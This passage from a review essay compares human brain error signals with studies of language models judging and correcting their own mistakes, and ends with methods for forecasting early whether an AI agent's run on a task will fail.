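Kumaran and colleagues recorded the residual stream during the second prompt, at the newline just after the answer. A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so at the newline the network has processed the question and the answer but not the request to check. The researchers trained linear probes on these activations at layer 30 of 62. They compared the probes with measures that don't require access to activations, such as the probability Gemma had given to its answer's tokens and its stated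 confidence.

| What the score had to predict (AUROC) | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Combination without activations | Probe at the newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y or N, all answers | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Y or N, wrong answers only | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether a changed answer was right (856 errors) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The probe predicted Gemma's verdict almost perfectly from activations that preceded the request for it, but the verdict was often mistaken. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the Y or N and only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. In this respect, the score is more like the error positivity than the ERN, because the error positivity tracks the errors people report.

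Knowing which errors the model can fix would be more useful for triggering corrections automatically. About a third of the changed answers came out right, and no outward measure predicted which ones. The probe did, but only modestly. It reached 0.68 in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba. It reached 0.86 when Gemma classified the relation between two sentences, but the right label was "neutral" in every case analysed, which may have made the task easier. To check whether the probe only picks up how well the model knows a topic, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones to measure knowledge. The probe still improved the predictions after they accounted for this.

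Kumaran and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from decision neuroscience. Confidence in a first-order system is just the strength of the signal that produced the choice, while a second-order system has a partly separate evaluation that can conflict with the choice. They argue that a first-order model could never conclude that its answer was wrong, because the answer it chose is always the one it rated highest. This holds for a choice between two options, but in open-ended trivia the top answer might have a probability of only 20 percent, and a first-order model could reasonably rate it as probably wrong. A better argument is that, among the wrong answers in the table, token probabilities barely predicted which ones Gemma would reject, so its verdicts must depend largely on something else.

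To test causation, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, so that the model no longer had the particular answer it was checking. Its sensitivity to errors, d′, fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 would mean that its verdicts were unrelated to correctness. The researchers then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring the newline at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74 percent of the loss. Restoring certain later tokens had no effect, even though probes could decode the verdict there too. Ablating the newline had an effect only when the last token of the answer was also ablated. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with only that last token ablated and 0.31 with both ablated.

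The newline therefore holds a usable copy of information that is also in the last answer token, but this information may not yet be an evaluation of the answer. The averaging had removed the answer's identity, so restoring any activation that carried the identity would help later layers judge the answer.

Gemma seemed to be better at catching mistakes presented as someone else's than its own. It approved 31 percent of plausible wrong answers that the prompt attributed to "the candidate", compared with 59 percent of its own wrong answers in the same set of questions. However, its own errors all came from questions it had got wrong, while the substitute answers covered every question, including the many it had got right. Knowing the right answer makes a wrong one much easier to reject, so the gap may not reflect a bias towards its own work.

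### Recovery from steering

A model that restarts its answer unprompted more closely resembles a person who corrects a wrong button press before anyone points it out. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, provoked such restarts by steering. They asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while adding a direction for an unrelated topic to the residual stream at every token. They set the steering strength so that a judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, would score first attempts at about 30 out of 100. In one response, steered with a latent for body positions, Llama-3.3-70B explained probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation that scored 75, although it included Snell's law from optics.

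Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8 percent the last attempt scored higher than the first. The other four models, all smaller, recovered in less than 1 percent. The judge counted only restarts that the model put into words, so these figures leave out unstated recoveries. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

McKenzie and colleagues looked for an internal signal by comparing activations for answers paired with their own questions and for the same answers shuffled onto other questions, which identified 26 latents. They then aligned 146 successful recoveries at the point where the correction began, as ERN researchers align errors at the key press. During the off-topic text, the 26 latents had a mean activation of 0.0119, 4.4 times the baseline of 0.0027 from 50 episodes where the model answered properly from the start. Their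 activity began to fall as the correction approached and stayed at 2.1 times the baseline afterwards.

This comparison can't separate a model that is about to restart from one that is only off topic, because the baseline episodes contained neither off-topic text nor a restart. Some difference was also likely because the search selected latents that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic text, though about half of the 26 were no more active on off-topic text, or were less active. A better baseline would be steered responses that drifted just as far but never restarted. Many should be available, since first attempts averaged only 26 points and more than 90% of responses had no restart. Until someone makes that comparison, it remains possible that the latents are only a state signal for being off topic and carry no information about whether a correction is coming.

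Another set of latents stayed low during the off-topic text, began to rise before the correction and peaked shortly after it started. The researchers chose these latents because their labels mention apologies, mistakes or self-correction, although such labels are often unreliable. But the averages group about six tokens at a time and have a smooth curve fitted through them, and a language model marked where each correction began. Smoothing and misplaced markers can each make a sharp rise at the correction look like a gradual rise before it, much as filters can make a brain wave appear to start early. The averages also don't show whether the rise would be visible in a single response.

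Ablation gives stronger evidence that the 26 latents matter. Setting them to zero reduced the share of responses with a restart from 7.4 to 5.5 percent and hardly changed the quality of first attempts. Ablating random latents with similar activity left the rate at 7.9 percent. The reduction was therefore specific to the 26 latents, but about three quarters of the restarts still happened without them.

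On 20 new prompts the effect went in the same direction, but there were very few recoveries, about 12 in 239 responses before ablation and 9 in 238 after. The researchers also ablated only the latents that are more active on off-topic text, and then only those more active on on-topic text. Both ablations reduced recoveries. If the 26 latents simply detected off-topic text, ablating the ones more active on on-topic text should have made little difference.

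### Restarts without steering

A control experiment removes the need to assume that Llama-3.3-70B monitors its own activations and reacts when something pushes them off course. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses and gave them to the same model as though it had already written them, a technique called prefilling. They left the steering off, so the model had the off-topic text but no disturbance in its activations.

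The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 percent of cases after a 500-character opening and in 11.3 to 13.5 percent after longer ones. On the same prompts, the steered model restarted in 2 to 3 percent of cases. The unsteered model's corrections improved the answer about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for the steered model's.

The two rates are not perfectly comparable. The experiment needed long stretches of off-topic text, so it excluded prompts where the steered model had corrected itself early, which is why the steered model's rate is below the earlier 7.4 percent. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the gap. The unsteered model never restarted in thousands of ordinary responses, yet it did so about one time in ten when its own answer appeared to have gone off topic. Reading the text is enough to trigger a restart, and no internal monitor is needed to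 explain it. If anything, steering makes restarts less likely.

The model must still somehow represent that the text doesn't fit the question, and the 26 latents may be part of that representation. Models carry similar information about text that they only read. In *In Machina N400*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, 1,520 sentences, half of which ended in an impossible word (a baker "bakes sunlight"). A classifier could reliably tell the two kinds apart only in layers 18 to 30 of 32, with a best AUROC of 0.72. The title refers to the N400, a brain wave that follows an unexpected word by about 400 milliseconds, but they caution that a late layer and a late brain wave need not involve the same mechanism. Phi-2 had not made these errors itself, so a similar signal after a model's own error could appear just because the error is now part of the text.

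In people, timing helps separate self-monitoring from a reaction to the result, because the ERN comes too early to depend on feedback. A language model has no such interval between writing a token and reading it. Prefilling, which puts text the model didn't write into its response, can separate the two explanations instead. It has no human equivalent, because an experimenter can't insert a key press that a volunteer didn't make. The same two explanations are possible for Gemma's newline signal, which Kumaran and colleagues recorded while the model reread its answer in a new prompt. A probe trained on Gemma's own answers also predicted its verdicts on clearly wrong substitute answers, with an AUROC of 0.84. The signal therefore seems to be largely an assessment of whether an answer fits a question, regardless of who wrote it.

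Prompting and training can also change how often a model restarts without making its corrections any better. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, but about the same share of them succeeded. Training the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction had a similar effect. A detector tuned to restarts might therefore respond to a habit of announcing corrections and miss errors that the model never announces.

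Prefilling explains how a restart begins, but not how the model stays on topic afterwards while the steering continues. Part of the reason is probably that a few on-topic sentences make the next ones easier. To measure this, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 recoveries and compared three kinds of text, all produced under steering, on a simple relevance score. Text with no opening averaged 8.7. Text that followed an on-topic opening averaged 30.4, where the opening was written without steering and matched the length of the corrected part of the original response. Text that followed the model's real corrections averaged 54.5. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement over no opening.

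McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the other half. The model's own correction may be better context than a generic opening, correcting itself may activate other mechanisms, or the model may use the disturbance as a clue to what to suppress. Selection could also explain part of it, because an episode counted as a recovery only if the later attempt scored higher than the first, while the text after the substitute openings did not have to meet that condition. A fairer comparison would rerun the model many times from the start of each correction and score every continuation, including the failures.

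### Stated confidence during a calculation

In both of these studies, the model could look back over finished text. An agent working through a long task would ideally notice a mistake as it happens, so some developers ask models to state their confidence after every step. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested this approach on school and competition mathematics with four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each step, the model rated its confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which never saw these ratings, then located the first wrong step. On 100 flawed solutions with known errors, it had picked exactly the right step 85 times.

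Theron analysed 2,017 solutions that contained an error, to problems that the same model sometimes solved. At the first wrong step, average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1 and 99.9 percent. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7 percent of errors in Llama-3.1-8B, and at no more than 1.6 percent in the other three models. It also fell that much at 4.1 percent of comparable steps in Llama's correct solutions, so even the 8.7 percent figure overstates the signal.

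Step position could also inflate the ratings' scores. Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track, so later steps were more likely to be off track whatever the model wrote. The step number alone had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, better than any of the confidence ratings. A rating that only fell as the solution got longer would have looked like error detection. When Theron compared only steps at the same position, the ratings had AUROCs between 0.500 and 0.561.

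These results conflict with Gemma's less than they seem to. Gemma's stated confidence predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of 0.74, but it was rating finished answers to thousands of different questions, and some of that score could come from recognizing which questions were hard. Theron's choice of problems and comparison of steps at the same position greatly reduce the influence of difficulty. Qwen 2.5 7B appears in both studies. It could reject many of its wrong trivia answers when asked, but its running confidence barely predicted its mistakes in mathematics. Theron measured what the models wrote and not their activations, so a probe might still find a signal at the wrong step that the stated confidence doesn't reflect.

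The models did respond to doubt when someone else supplied it. Theron cut solutions off just after the first error, inserted a confidence rating of either 10 or 95 percent, and let the model continue. Llama reached the right answer 20.8 percent of the time with the low rating and 10.6 percent with the high one. In Phi-4, the largest of the four models, the low rating raised the figure from 2.0 to 24.5 percent. But after a correct step, the low rating reduced Llama's success rate from 81.8 to 68.8 percent.

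This makes it possible to calculate how accurate an alarm has to be before it is worth acting on. If a share $\pi$ of the alarms are correct, the average change in accuracy per alarm is

$$\pi \times \text{gain} - (1-\pi) \times \text{loss},$$

where the gain is the improvement after a real error and the loss is the damage after a false alarm. Acting on alarms helps only if $\pi$ is greater than loss / (gain + loss). For Llama, that is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56 percent. When the prompt also told the models to re-examine their work whenever confidence fell below 50 percent, the threshold was about 21 percent for Phi-4 and 81 percent for Mistral-7B. The same alarm could therefore help one model and harm another. Moving a cursor back one step after a false alarm costs very little by comparison.

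### Measures of conflict inside models

If the conflict theory of the ERN applied to language models, two incompatible answers would be active together, most strongly just after an error. Several papers measure something called conflict inside a model, but it is different from this joint activation.

The paper closest in name first appeared in May 2026 as *Modeling Implicit Conflict Monitoring Mechanisms against Stereotypes in LLMs* and was later retitled *I CAN DEBIAS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It tests for stereotypes with questions that can't be settled from the information given, so the right choice is always "can't answer". One question describes Daniel and Susan both facing hard maths questions in a job interview and asks who is good at maths. For each social category, the researchers took ten cases where the model gave a stereotyped answer and ten where it didn't. They then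 searched the attention layers for neurons whose effect was similar within each set but different between the two. Switching these neurons off in Llama-3.1-8B reduced the share of right answers from 76 to 3 percent, while switching off random neurons reduced it only to 69 percent.

The neurons clearly matter for this task, but the method doesn't measure whether the stereotyped and unbiased answers are active together, or when. Zhang and colleagues chose the neurons by the outcome, so the neurons could belong to any process that differs between the two sets of cases. Accuracy would also collapse if the model lost the ability to choose "can't answer", whichever name it picked instead. The revised text no longer uses the conflict framing, which seems right, since the method shared only a name with the brain theory.

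*Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closer, because it compares two rival answers at every step of a model's reasoning. Its signal is the model's relative preference for the stereotyped answer over "not enough information". Suppose this preference is the stereotyped answer's share of the two activations. It is then highest when the stereotyped answer is much more active than the alternative, which is when conflict is low. In the earlier flanker example, activations of 0.9 and 0.05 produced far less conflict than 0.6 and 0.5, but they give a preference of about 0.95, compared with 0.55.

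Other work studies conflicting information. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) defines "conflict awareness" as how easily a linear classifier can detect from a model's activations that the evidence conflicts. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) tracks how often conflict states occur, token by token, while a model reasons from conflicting text and images. Neither is a measure of response conflict, because a model can clearly favor one answer even when its sources disagree.

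The best behavioural parallel comes from the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a colour word. The word is incongruent if it spells a different colour. People do better on an incongruent word if the previous word was also incongruent, supposedly because the first conflict made them increase their control. Xiaoyang Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, found the same pattern in 12 of 13 models that process images and text. In one of them, InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu also found a group of features that were more active on incongruent words that followed another incongruent word. Ablating these features raised the error rate on such words from 2.5 to 20.8 percent, and on incongruent words that followed a congruent one from 17.5 to 59.2 percent, but barely affected performance on congruent words.

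The features were most active where the model made fewer errors. A conflict monitor should be least active there, because a word that causes less interference also causes less conflict. The features look more like part of the control process that a monitor is supposed to trigger. They may not be specific to control either, since the model sometimes wrote the word "ink" instead of a colour when they were ablated. Hu also suggests that an incongruent first word may just make the instructions clearer.

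A direct test of the brain theory would track two rival answers through a run, multiply their activations at each token, and check whether the product peaks between an error and its correction. To distinguish conflict from ordinary uncertainty, the test would have to use activations from before the language model turns its scores into probabilities, because the probabilities of the two answers can't add up to more than 1. If there are only two possible answers, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the product is $p(1-p)$, which only measures how uncertain the model is. The flanker model has no such limit, so both of its response units can be strongly active or nearly inactive at the same time.

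## Brain activity in the seconds before a human error

The error signals described so far come after the mistake. Several groups have looked for earlier changes in brain activity, and they report finding them between a tenth of a second and half a minute before the error. Most of these results are averages over many errors. They are mainly evidence of a state in which errors are more likely, rather than a forecast that the next response will be wrong.

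### Slow changes over half a minute

*Prediction of human errors by maladaptive changes in event-related brain networks* (Eichele, Debener and colleagues, 2008) reports the longest lead time. The researchers used functional MRI, a kind of brain scan, on volunteers doing the flanker task (13 of them, according to Live Science's *How Wandering Minds Lead to Mistakes*). The slow blood-oxygen response to one display overlaps with the response to the next, so the researchers had to estimate each trial's contribution separately. Two changes began about 30 seconds before an error. The default mode network, a set of regions that usually becomes less active during a demanding task, stayed more active than usual, and activity fell in regions associated with keeping up effort. Together, these changes "raised the probability of future errors".

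In the flanker task, it would be hard to tell from any early brain signal which trial will go wrong. A later experiment by some of the same researchers found errors on 9.2 percent of incongruent displays and 2.0 percent of congruent ones, so 82 percent of all errors came from incongruent displays. The computer chooses the displays more or less at random, so even a perfect reading of someone's brain 30 seconds earlier couldn't reveal which display was coming.

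*Neural markers of errors as endophenotypes in neuropsychiatric disorders* (Manoach and Agam, 2013), a review, similarly says that the default-network changes may contribute to errors but are not specific to them. It also notes that the network's usual quietening returns after an error. This makes gradual tiredness over the session an unlikely explanation for the changes, because tiredness wouldn't disappear after each mistake.

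The pattern does not hold in every task. Bogler, Vowinkel and colleagues (2017) reported nearly the opposite in *Default Network Activity Is Associated with Better Performance in a Vigilance Task*. In *Neural Activity Changes Associated with Impulsive Responding*, volunteers pressed a key for most stimuli and held back for a few. Faster presses predicted errors, but activity in the regions linked to response speed did not fall significantly before the errors.

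O'Connell, Dockree and colleagues (2009), in *Uncovering the Neural Signature of Lapsing Attention*, looked for slow changes in the EEG before errors. Their 21 volunteers watched a flickering pattern that changed every 800 milliseconds and pressed a key when one version stayed for 1,120 milliseconds. Everyone could do this perfectly in a short practice, but they missed 36 percent of the long patterns in the main task. The alpha rhythm (8 to 14 cycles per second) at the back of the head was stronger before misses than before hits, and this difference began about 20 seconds before the long pattern. A frontal wave was also smaller in the last three or four seconds before a miss. The brain's response to the flicker was almost identical before hits and misses, so their basic vision was apparently still working normally.

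The figure of 20 seconds depends partly on a lenient threshold. O'Connell and colleagues compared hits and misses in 19 overlapping time bins and counted differences with a p-value below 0.1, instead of the usual 0.05. The last 14 bins met that threshold. A long target also appeared about every nine seconds, so the half minute before a miss usually contained around three earlier targets. If misses tend to cluster, some of those targets were probably missed too, and part of the apparent lead time to one miss may be activity around another. The result is good evidence that a lapse-prone state can last for many seconds, but it doesn't show that a single miss builds up over 20 seconds.

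### The trial before an error

In a 2003 study of only seven people, Richard Ridderinkhof and colleagues reported that the scalp voltage just after the last correct response before an error was more positive than after correct responses followed by another correct one. They called this difference the error-preceding positivity and suggested that the brain's monitoring system had briefly disengaged.

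Hajcak, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2005), in *Error-preceding brain activity*, repeated the comparison in samples of 14, 40 and 20 people. People speed up before errors, and response speed affects the voltage, so the researchers paired each trial before an error with a correct trial of nearly the same reaction time. In all three samples, the positivity appeared one trial before the error, which was roughly two to six seconds depending on the experiment. It was about 1 microvolt in the group of 40. The effect was about 0.6 standard deviations of the variation between people in the first sample and 0.4 in the second.

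Its timing was less consistent. In the first sample, Hajcak and colleagues found the difference in the 100 milliseconds after the response, as Ridderinkhof's group had. In the third, it was not significant in that window but was from 100 to 400 milliseconds. They suggest that switching from a mouse to a keyboard might explain the delay. That is possible, but a positivity that can occur anywhere in the 400 milliseconds after a response is easier to find than one with a fixed time.

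In *Mal-adaptation of event-related EEG responses preceding performance errors*, Heike Eichele, Juvodden and colleagues (2010) found a smaller effect in the largest sample, 70 people doing a flanker task. They measured the voltage 310 to 350 milliseconds after the display appeared, when conflict normally produces a negative wave. On the trial before an error, the voltage was 0.34 microvolts more positive than usual and responses were 11 milliseconds faster. Both changes built up over five trials. If the voltage varied by 5 microvolts from trial to trial, a detector using only this measurement would have an AUROC of about 0.52, close to guessing.

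Part of the build-up also comes from the sequence of displays. Congruent displays, which are easier, made up 63 percent of the trials just before errors, compared with about half of all trials. After several easy displays, people respond faster and are less prepared for a difficult one. Heike Eichele and colleagues statistically removed the direct effects of display type and repetition, and the voltage difference remained. Still, recent displays alone would predict errors to some extent, so a brain signal is useful for forecasting only if it improves on that prediction.

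Masaki, Murphy and colleagues (2012), in *Foreshadowing of Performance Accuracy by Event-Related Potentials*, wondered whether the error-preceding positivity came from the use of conflict tasks. Errors often follow congruent displays, which produce a smaller negative wave after a correct response. The average before errors could therefore look more positive only because it contains more congruent trials. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the results of Hajcak and colleagues, who found similar numbers of incongruent trials in the two averages.

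Masaki and colleagues used a task with very little conflict before the error. An arrow pointed up or down, and 19 volunteers pressed the matching key. The arrow nearly always alternated, so people fell into a rhythm of left and right key presses. It repeated on 5 percent of trials, and the volunteers pressed the wrong key on about half of those. The researchers examined the five easy trials before each repeat.

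The researchers did not find the error-preceding positivity. Over the five trials, the positive wave after the response was smaller before errors (2.5 microvolts) than before correct responses (2.9 microvolts). However, this comparison did not match reaction times, and people were about 10 milliseconds faster before errors, which weakens the evidence for a reversal. On the last trial before the repeat, where the researchers matched reaction times, the positive wave did not differ significantly.

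On the last trial, the earlier negative wave measured −1.7 microvolts before errors and −2.6 before correct responses of matched speed. This positive shift was similar in size to the one Hajcak and colleagues had found. Across all five trials without speed matching, however, the negative wave was slightly larger before errors. The direction of the effect therefore depends on which wave researchers measure and whether they match for speed. Masaki and colleagues conclude that signals before errors may be specific to the task, so a detector trained on one task could easily fail on another.

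### Changes just before the wrong response

A particular error should be easiest to predict just before the response. In *Nobody Is Perfect*, Maidhof, Rieger and colleagues (2009) recorded brain activity in ten expert pianists as they played fast patterns from memory, blindfolded. Each pianist contributed an average of 62 wrong notes and 682 correct ones. The voltage was more negative before wrong notes than before correct ones, and the difference was largest about 100 milliseconds before the note sounded. Maidhof and colleagues conclude that the brain detects some errors before the finger finishes making them, by comparing the expected result of a movement with the intended one.

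The pianists' signal came before the sound, but not necessarily before the wrong movement. A piano key takes time to go down, and the pianists pressed wrong keys more slowly than right ones. In early experiments, the same delay between muscle activity and key press had made the ERN seem to start before the error. The pianists' signal may well be an error signal that comes early enough to soften the note. That would still be useful, but it would not predict the wrong movement.

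The negativity before wrong notes could also come from activity related to the previous note. Wrong notes came 407 milliseconds after the note before, compared with 367 for correct notes. The researchers measured the voltage from 150 to 80 milliseconds before each note, which was 257 to 327 milliseconds after the previous key press for wrong notes and 217 to 287 milliseconds after it for correct notes. The two averages therefore contain different parts of the response to the previous note. Maidhof (2013) raises this problem in *Error monitoring in musicians* and recommends comparing wrong notes with correct notes played equally late. The review also describes later piano studies that found a similar negativity closer to the note, 70 to 20 milliseconds before it. One of them found the effect even with a method designed to separate overlapping responses.

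Ora, Sekiguchi and Miyake (2015), in *Dynamic scalp topography reveals neural signs just before performance errors*, also matched trials by reaction time and found a difference within the error trial itself. Ten people took a test of attention, and voltage was more positive on error trials from about 30 milliseconds after the symbol appeared, several hundred milliseconds before a typical response. But the researchers had filtered out signals slower than three cycles per second. Because a large negative wave followed each error, this filter could have created an artificial positive wave before it.

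Estiveira, Dias and colleagues (2022) tested 20 people in *An Action-Independent Role for Midfrontal Theta Activity Prior to Error Commission*. They found that midfrontal theta, a brain rhythm over the front and middle of the head that becomes stronger after errors, was weaker before them. This was true of both key presses and eye movements, so the finding is more general than most of the others in this section. They note, however, that earlier studies disagree about whether the rhythm should rise or fall before a good response.

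Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, came closest to forecasting individual misses. Their volunteers watched coloured dots move towards an object on a screen. Most dots turned away in time, and the volunteers had to press a button if one didn't. The researchers recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity and trained classifiers to read a dot's direction and its distance from the object. They then used such measures to predict misses more than a second before they happened. A dot took about 1.2 seconds to reach its turning point, so the prediction concerns a specific dot the person was already watching. This is more useful than a general warning of tiredness, provided the prediction doesn't also reflect tiredness.

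### Errors that come in bad stretches

Tiredness could confound the results of the dot experiment. When only 6 percent of the relevant dots required a response, the miss rate rose from 40 percent in the first block to 76 percent in the last. Any brain measure that also changed over the session would correlate with misses, even if it had nothing to do with individual dots.

A brain measure can differ between error and correct trials simply because it tracks fatigue. Suppose someone completes 500 trials while alert, with 2 percent errors, and then 500 while tired, with 10 percent errors. The measure is 0 throughout the first half and 1 throughout the second. Of the 60 errors, 50 come from the tired half, so the measure averages 0.83 on error trials. Of the 940 correct trials, 450 come from the tired half, so it averages 0.48 on those. Within each half the measure is constant, so it can't predict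 which trials will go wrong. The difference would also be nearly the same 20 trials before an error as one trial before.

*How to measure post-error slowing* (Dutilh et al., 2012) described this problem in research on why people respond more slowly after a mistake. Researchers usually subtracted the average reaction time after correct responses from the average after errors. If a person becomes slow and careless late in a session, most of the trials after errors come from that period, and the subtraction shows slowing even if errors don't affect speed. If the person makes most errors while rushing, the subtraction can hide real slowing. The paper proposed comparing the trial after each error with the trial before the same error. The two are moments apart, so gradual changes in speed affect both about equally.

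The trial after an error is a poor comparison for signals that come before the error, because the error has changed it. In Heike Eichele and colleagues' experiment, people slowed by 42 milliseconds after a mistake. *People are more error-prone after committing an error* also describes lower accuracy on the next trial, which is another reason why errors cluster. A better comparison is with correct trials from the same short stretch that don't directly follow an error. Ora and colleagues came close to this by matching reaction times within runs of about four minutes. Hajcak and colleagues matched on reaction time but not on position in the session, so they didn't directly rule out drift. However, they found no reliable positivity two trials before an error, which is some evidence against drift.

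In the study by O'Connell and colleagues, alpha stayed level before hits, which is evidence against drift as an explanation. Drift was a possible problem there too, because volunteers got worse during each three-minute block, but a steady rise in alpha over the block should have appeared before hits as well as misses.

Comparing nearby trials removes most of any brain signal that lasts for minutes, including one that correctly identifies a tired person. A railway company that wants to know when a driver needs a break can use such a signal, because it differs between good and bad periods. But a system that brakes the train just before the driver misses a trackside signal needs a difference in brain activity that remains when trials from the same period are compared.

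### Choosing the window after seeing the data

An ERP experiment gives researchers many places to look for a difference. In *How to get statistically significant effects in any ERP experiment (and why you shouldn't)*, Steven Luck and Nicholas Gaspelin (2017) explain how choosing the time window and electrodes after seeing the results produces false findings. If there is no real effect and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in $k$ independent tests is

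$$1 - 0.95^k.$$

Suppose researchers divide the second before an error into ten windows and test each at three electrodes, using a p-value threshold of 0.05. If the 30 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 79 percent. Neighbouring windows and electrodes record much of the same activity, so the true chance is lower, but still far above 5 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, would bring it down to 5 percent or less. This correction works only if the researchers count every test, including comparisons made by eye. Someone who looks at two curves and tests the point where they are furthest apart has in effect tested all the other points too.

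Maidhof and colleagues centred their windows on the largest differences between correct and wrong notes. The p-value for the window before the note was 0.018. About ten windows of the same length fit between the end of their baseline and the end of the chosen window. If these were independent and there was no real effect, at least one would reach 0.018 about 17 percent of the time. The later piano studies make a chance result less likely, although they would be stronger support if the effect had appeared in the original window. O'Connell and colleagues took a safer approach for brain waves before the target. They chose their windows from an average of all trials, hits and misses together, so the difference between the two could not influence the choice.

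The same risk arises when researchers search a language model for a warning signal. If they read 32 layers at 50 token positions before an event, they have 1,600 places to look. Even with no real signal, about 80 of them would pass a significance test at the 5 percent level by chance.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Even when an effect is real, measuring it where it looked largest in the same data exaggerates its size. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009) call this circular analysis, or double dipping, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. For example, researchers might pick the points in a brain scan that differ most between two conditions, then use the same scans to report the size of the difference at those points. Some points were picked partly because random noise made their difference look larger, and the same noise inflates the reported size.

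Reporting only the best of many probes can greatly inflate the score. Suppose a researcher tests probes on 50 runs that fail and 50 that succeed, and none of the probes can tell the two apart. Their AUROCs will average 0.5 but vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 32 independent probes, one per layer, would typically score about 0.62, and the best of 1,600 about 0.70. Probes at neighbouring layers and tokens are far from independent, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but a researcher can't tell from the best score alone how much of it is luck.

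The remedy is to choose the layer, token position or time window on one set of data and test it on another. If a researcher assigns single trials to the two sets at random, trials from the same period of tiredness end up in both, and a probe that has only learned to recognise that period will still do well. It is safer to keep each session, or all of a language model's runs from the same prompt, within one set.

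## Forecasting whether an AI agent's run will fail

An AI agent may take dozens of steps on a task, such as searching websites or editing files, before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Several groups have tried to forecast failure early in a run, so that an operator can stop the agent and use the computation elsewhere. Failure here means not completing the task, as distinct from deliberate rule-breaking. The reported scores are often high, but much of this reflects how hard the task is.

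### Stopping a run in its first few rounds

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed from the Start* that a linear probe can predict failure after a single round of interaction. They tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in two simulated environments. In TextCraft, the agent crafts an item by following a recipe with several stages. In WebShop, it searches an online shop and buys a product that matches a request. For each model, they recorded eight attempts at each of 100 TextCraft tasks and four at each of 200 WebShop tasks.

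After each round, a probe read the residual stream at the last token of the agent's action. In TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.86 after the first round. In WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. Each score covers only runs still going at that round, so later scores leave out runs that finished quickly.

To save computation, Ruan and colleagues put a gate at each of the first six rounds that stopped the run if the probe's score was above a threshold. Each added gate can stop more runs that would have succeeded. If two gates each let through 98 percent of such runs, between 96 and 98 percent pass both, depending on how many of the same runs the gates stop. The researchers therefore set a target for the share of these runs that pass all six gates, and searched for the thresholds that saved the most tokens while meeting it.

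With a target of keeping 90 percent of successful runs, the gates saved between 25 and 60 percent of generated tokens across the six combinations of model and environment. In WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B and a stricter target of 95 percent, the activation probe saved 42 percent of tokens, compared with 10 percent for a scorer that used only token probabilities, lengths and error messages. Other systems work without activations. For example, the method in *StopLoss* (2026) learns to predict failure from short windows of actions and observations.

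Ruan and colleagues never tested a probe on a task it had trained on. This prevents the probe from memorising tasks, but it can still learn what hard tasks look like and recognise a new hard task. Eight attempts at each task would be enough to check for this, but the published scores all combine results from different tasks.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example how well a predictor can score from task difficulty alone. An agent attempted two programming tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each, and solved the first nine times and the second once. A predictor could ignore the runs and give every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second.

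There are ten failures and ten successes, so the AUROC compares 100 pairs of one failure and one success. Nine failures come from the hard task and nine successes from the easy one, and in those 81 pairs the failure gets the higher score. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and have the same score, and each tie counts as half a win. In the last pair, the easy task's only failure scores below the hard task's only success. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, because all ten attempts have the same score.

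In general, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. In the Django example $w$ is 0.18. It shrinks quickly as tasks are added, because each run has only a few other attempts at its own task to pair with, but thousands of attempts at other tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed four public collections of repeated attempts, and in every one where they report $w$ it was below 0.0007. More than 99.93 percent of the pairs therefore compared different tasks or different models. At that weight, a monitor that went from guessing to perfection on same-task pairs would raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

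The largest collection has 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent, with three Llama models. The table compares a predictor that uses only the failure rate for each task and model with predictors that use the first few turns of the run.

| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
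| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
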